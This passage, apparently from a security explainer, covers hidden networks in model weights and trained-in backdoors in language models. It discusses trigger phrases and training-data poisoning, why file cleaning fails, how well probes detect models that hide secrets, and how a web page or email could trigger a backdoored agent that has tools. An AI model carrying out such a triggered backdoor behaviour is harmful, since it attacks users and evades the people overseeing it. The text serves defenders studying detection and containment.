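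A hidden payload can also be a second neural network. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to do two tasks. With the weights in their normal order, the network recognised objects in small pictures with 94.4% accuracy. When someone rearranged the weights using a secret key, it read house numbers with 98.0% accuracy. Networks trained for only one of the tasks were almost exactly as accurate.

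Someone still has to rearrange the weights to use this hidden network. It uses the same weights as the visible network, not just their low bits, so randomising those bits should damage it no more than it damages the visible network. Reshuffling the neurons should make the key useless, because the key relies on each weight's original position.

A trained-in backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker teaches a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attacker can train the model directly or poison its training data by adding harmful examples to data that someone else will use. The backdoor needs no key or extraction program, because the model's ordinary calculations produce the harmful output when it receives the trigger.

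Cleaning methods for stored payloads don't remove such a backdoor, because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Apart from small rounding errors, a reshuffled model gives the same answer as before to every input, including the trigger. Replacing the low bits leaves the model's useful abilities and its backdoor almost unchanged. Converting the file to safetensors doesn't help either, because the format keeps the weights that contain the backdoor.

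Further training might help remove a backdoor because it changes the model's behaviour, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe retraining and pruning as common ways to do this. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether these methods worked. The model will probably pass ordinary tests before and after they are used, since those tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

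Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* argues that inspecting a file cannot reveal such a backdoor, because a harmful model may differ from a harmless one only by subtle changes in its weights. Researchers have had some success examining models while they run. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) studied language models trained to hide secrets in ordinary-looking text. Simple classifiers called probes could recover the secrets from these models' final layers much more accurately than from those of unmodified models.

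*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tested two kinds of probe on a similar attack, using altered versions of five language models. At least one probe flagged every model in the main set, but one kind missed the altered Llama 3.1 8B and the other missed Qwen3 14B, so a defender would need both. Each has a false positive rate of about 5%, so using both could wrongly flag up to about 10% of clean models. The method also requires a clean copy of the original model for comparison. A probe for hidden secrets might not detect a backdoor that does something else.

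The harm a backdoor can do depends on what people let the model do. *Model Behavior*, an article on the technology site Hackster, describes a language model that Shrivu Shankar built with a hidden exploit affecting some of the source code it writes. That code is harmless until somebody runs it. A backdoored model with tools can run commands or send messages itself, so a trigger in a web page or email it reads could be enough to start an attack.

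A model with a backdoor that can issue commands resembles a Word document with a macro more than a picture with a payload in its pixels, because the surrounding software is designed to carry out those commands. But nobody can yet read a backdoor from a model's weights the way an analyst can read a macro's instructions. Defenders can limit the damage without finding the backdoor by running the model in a sandbox, keeping passwords out of its reach and requiring a person to approve risky actions.
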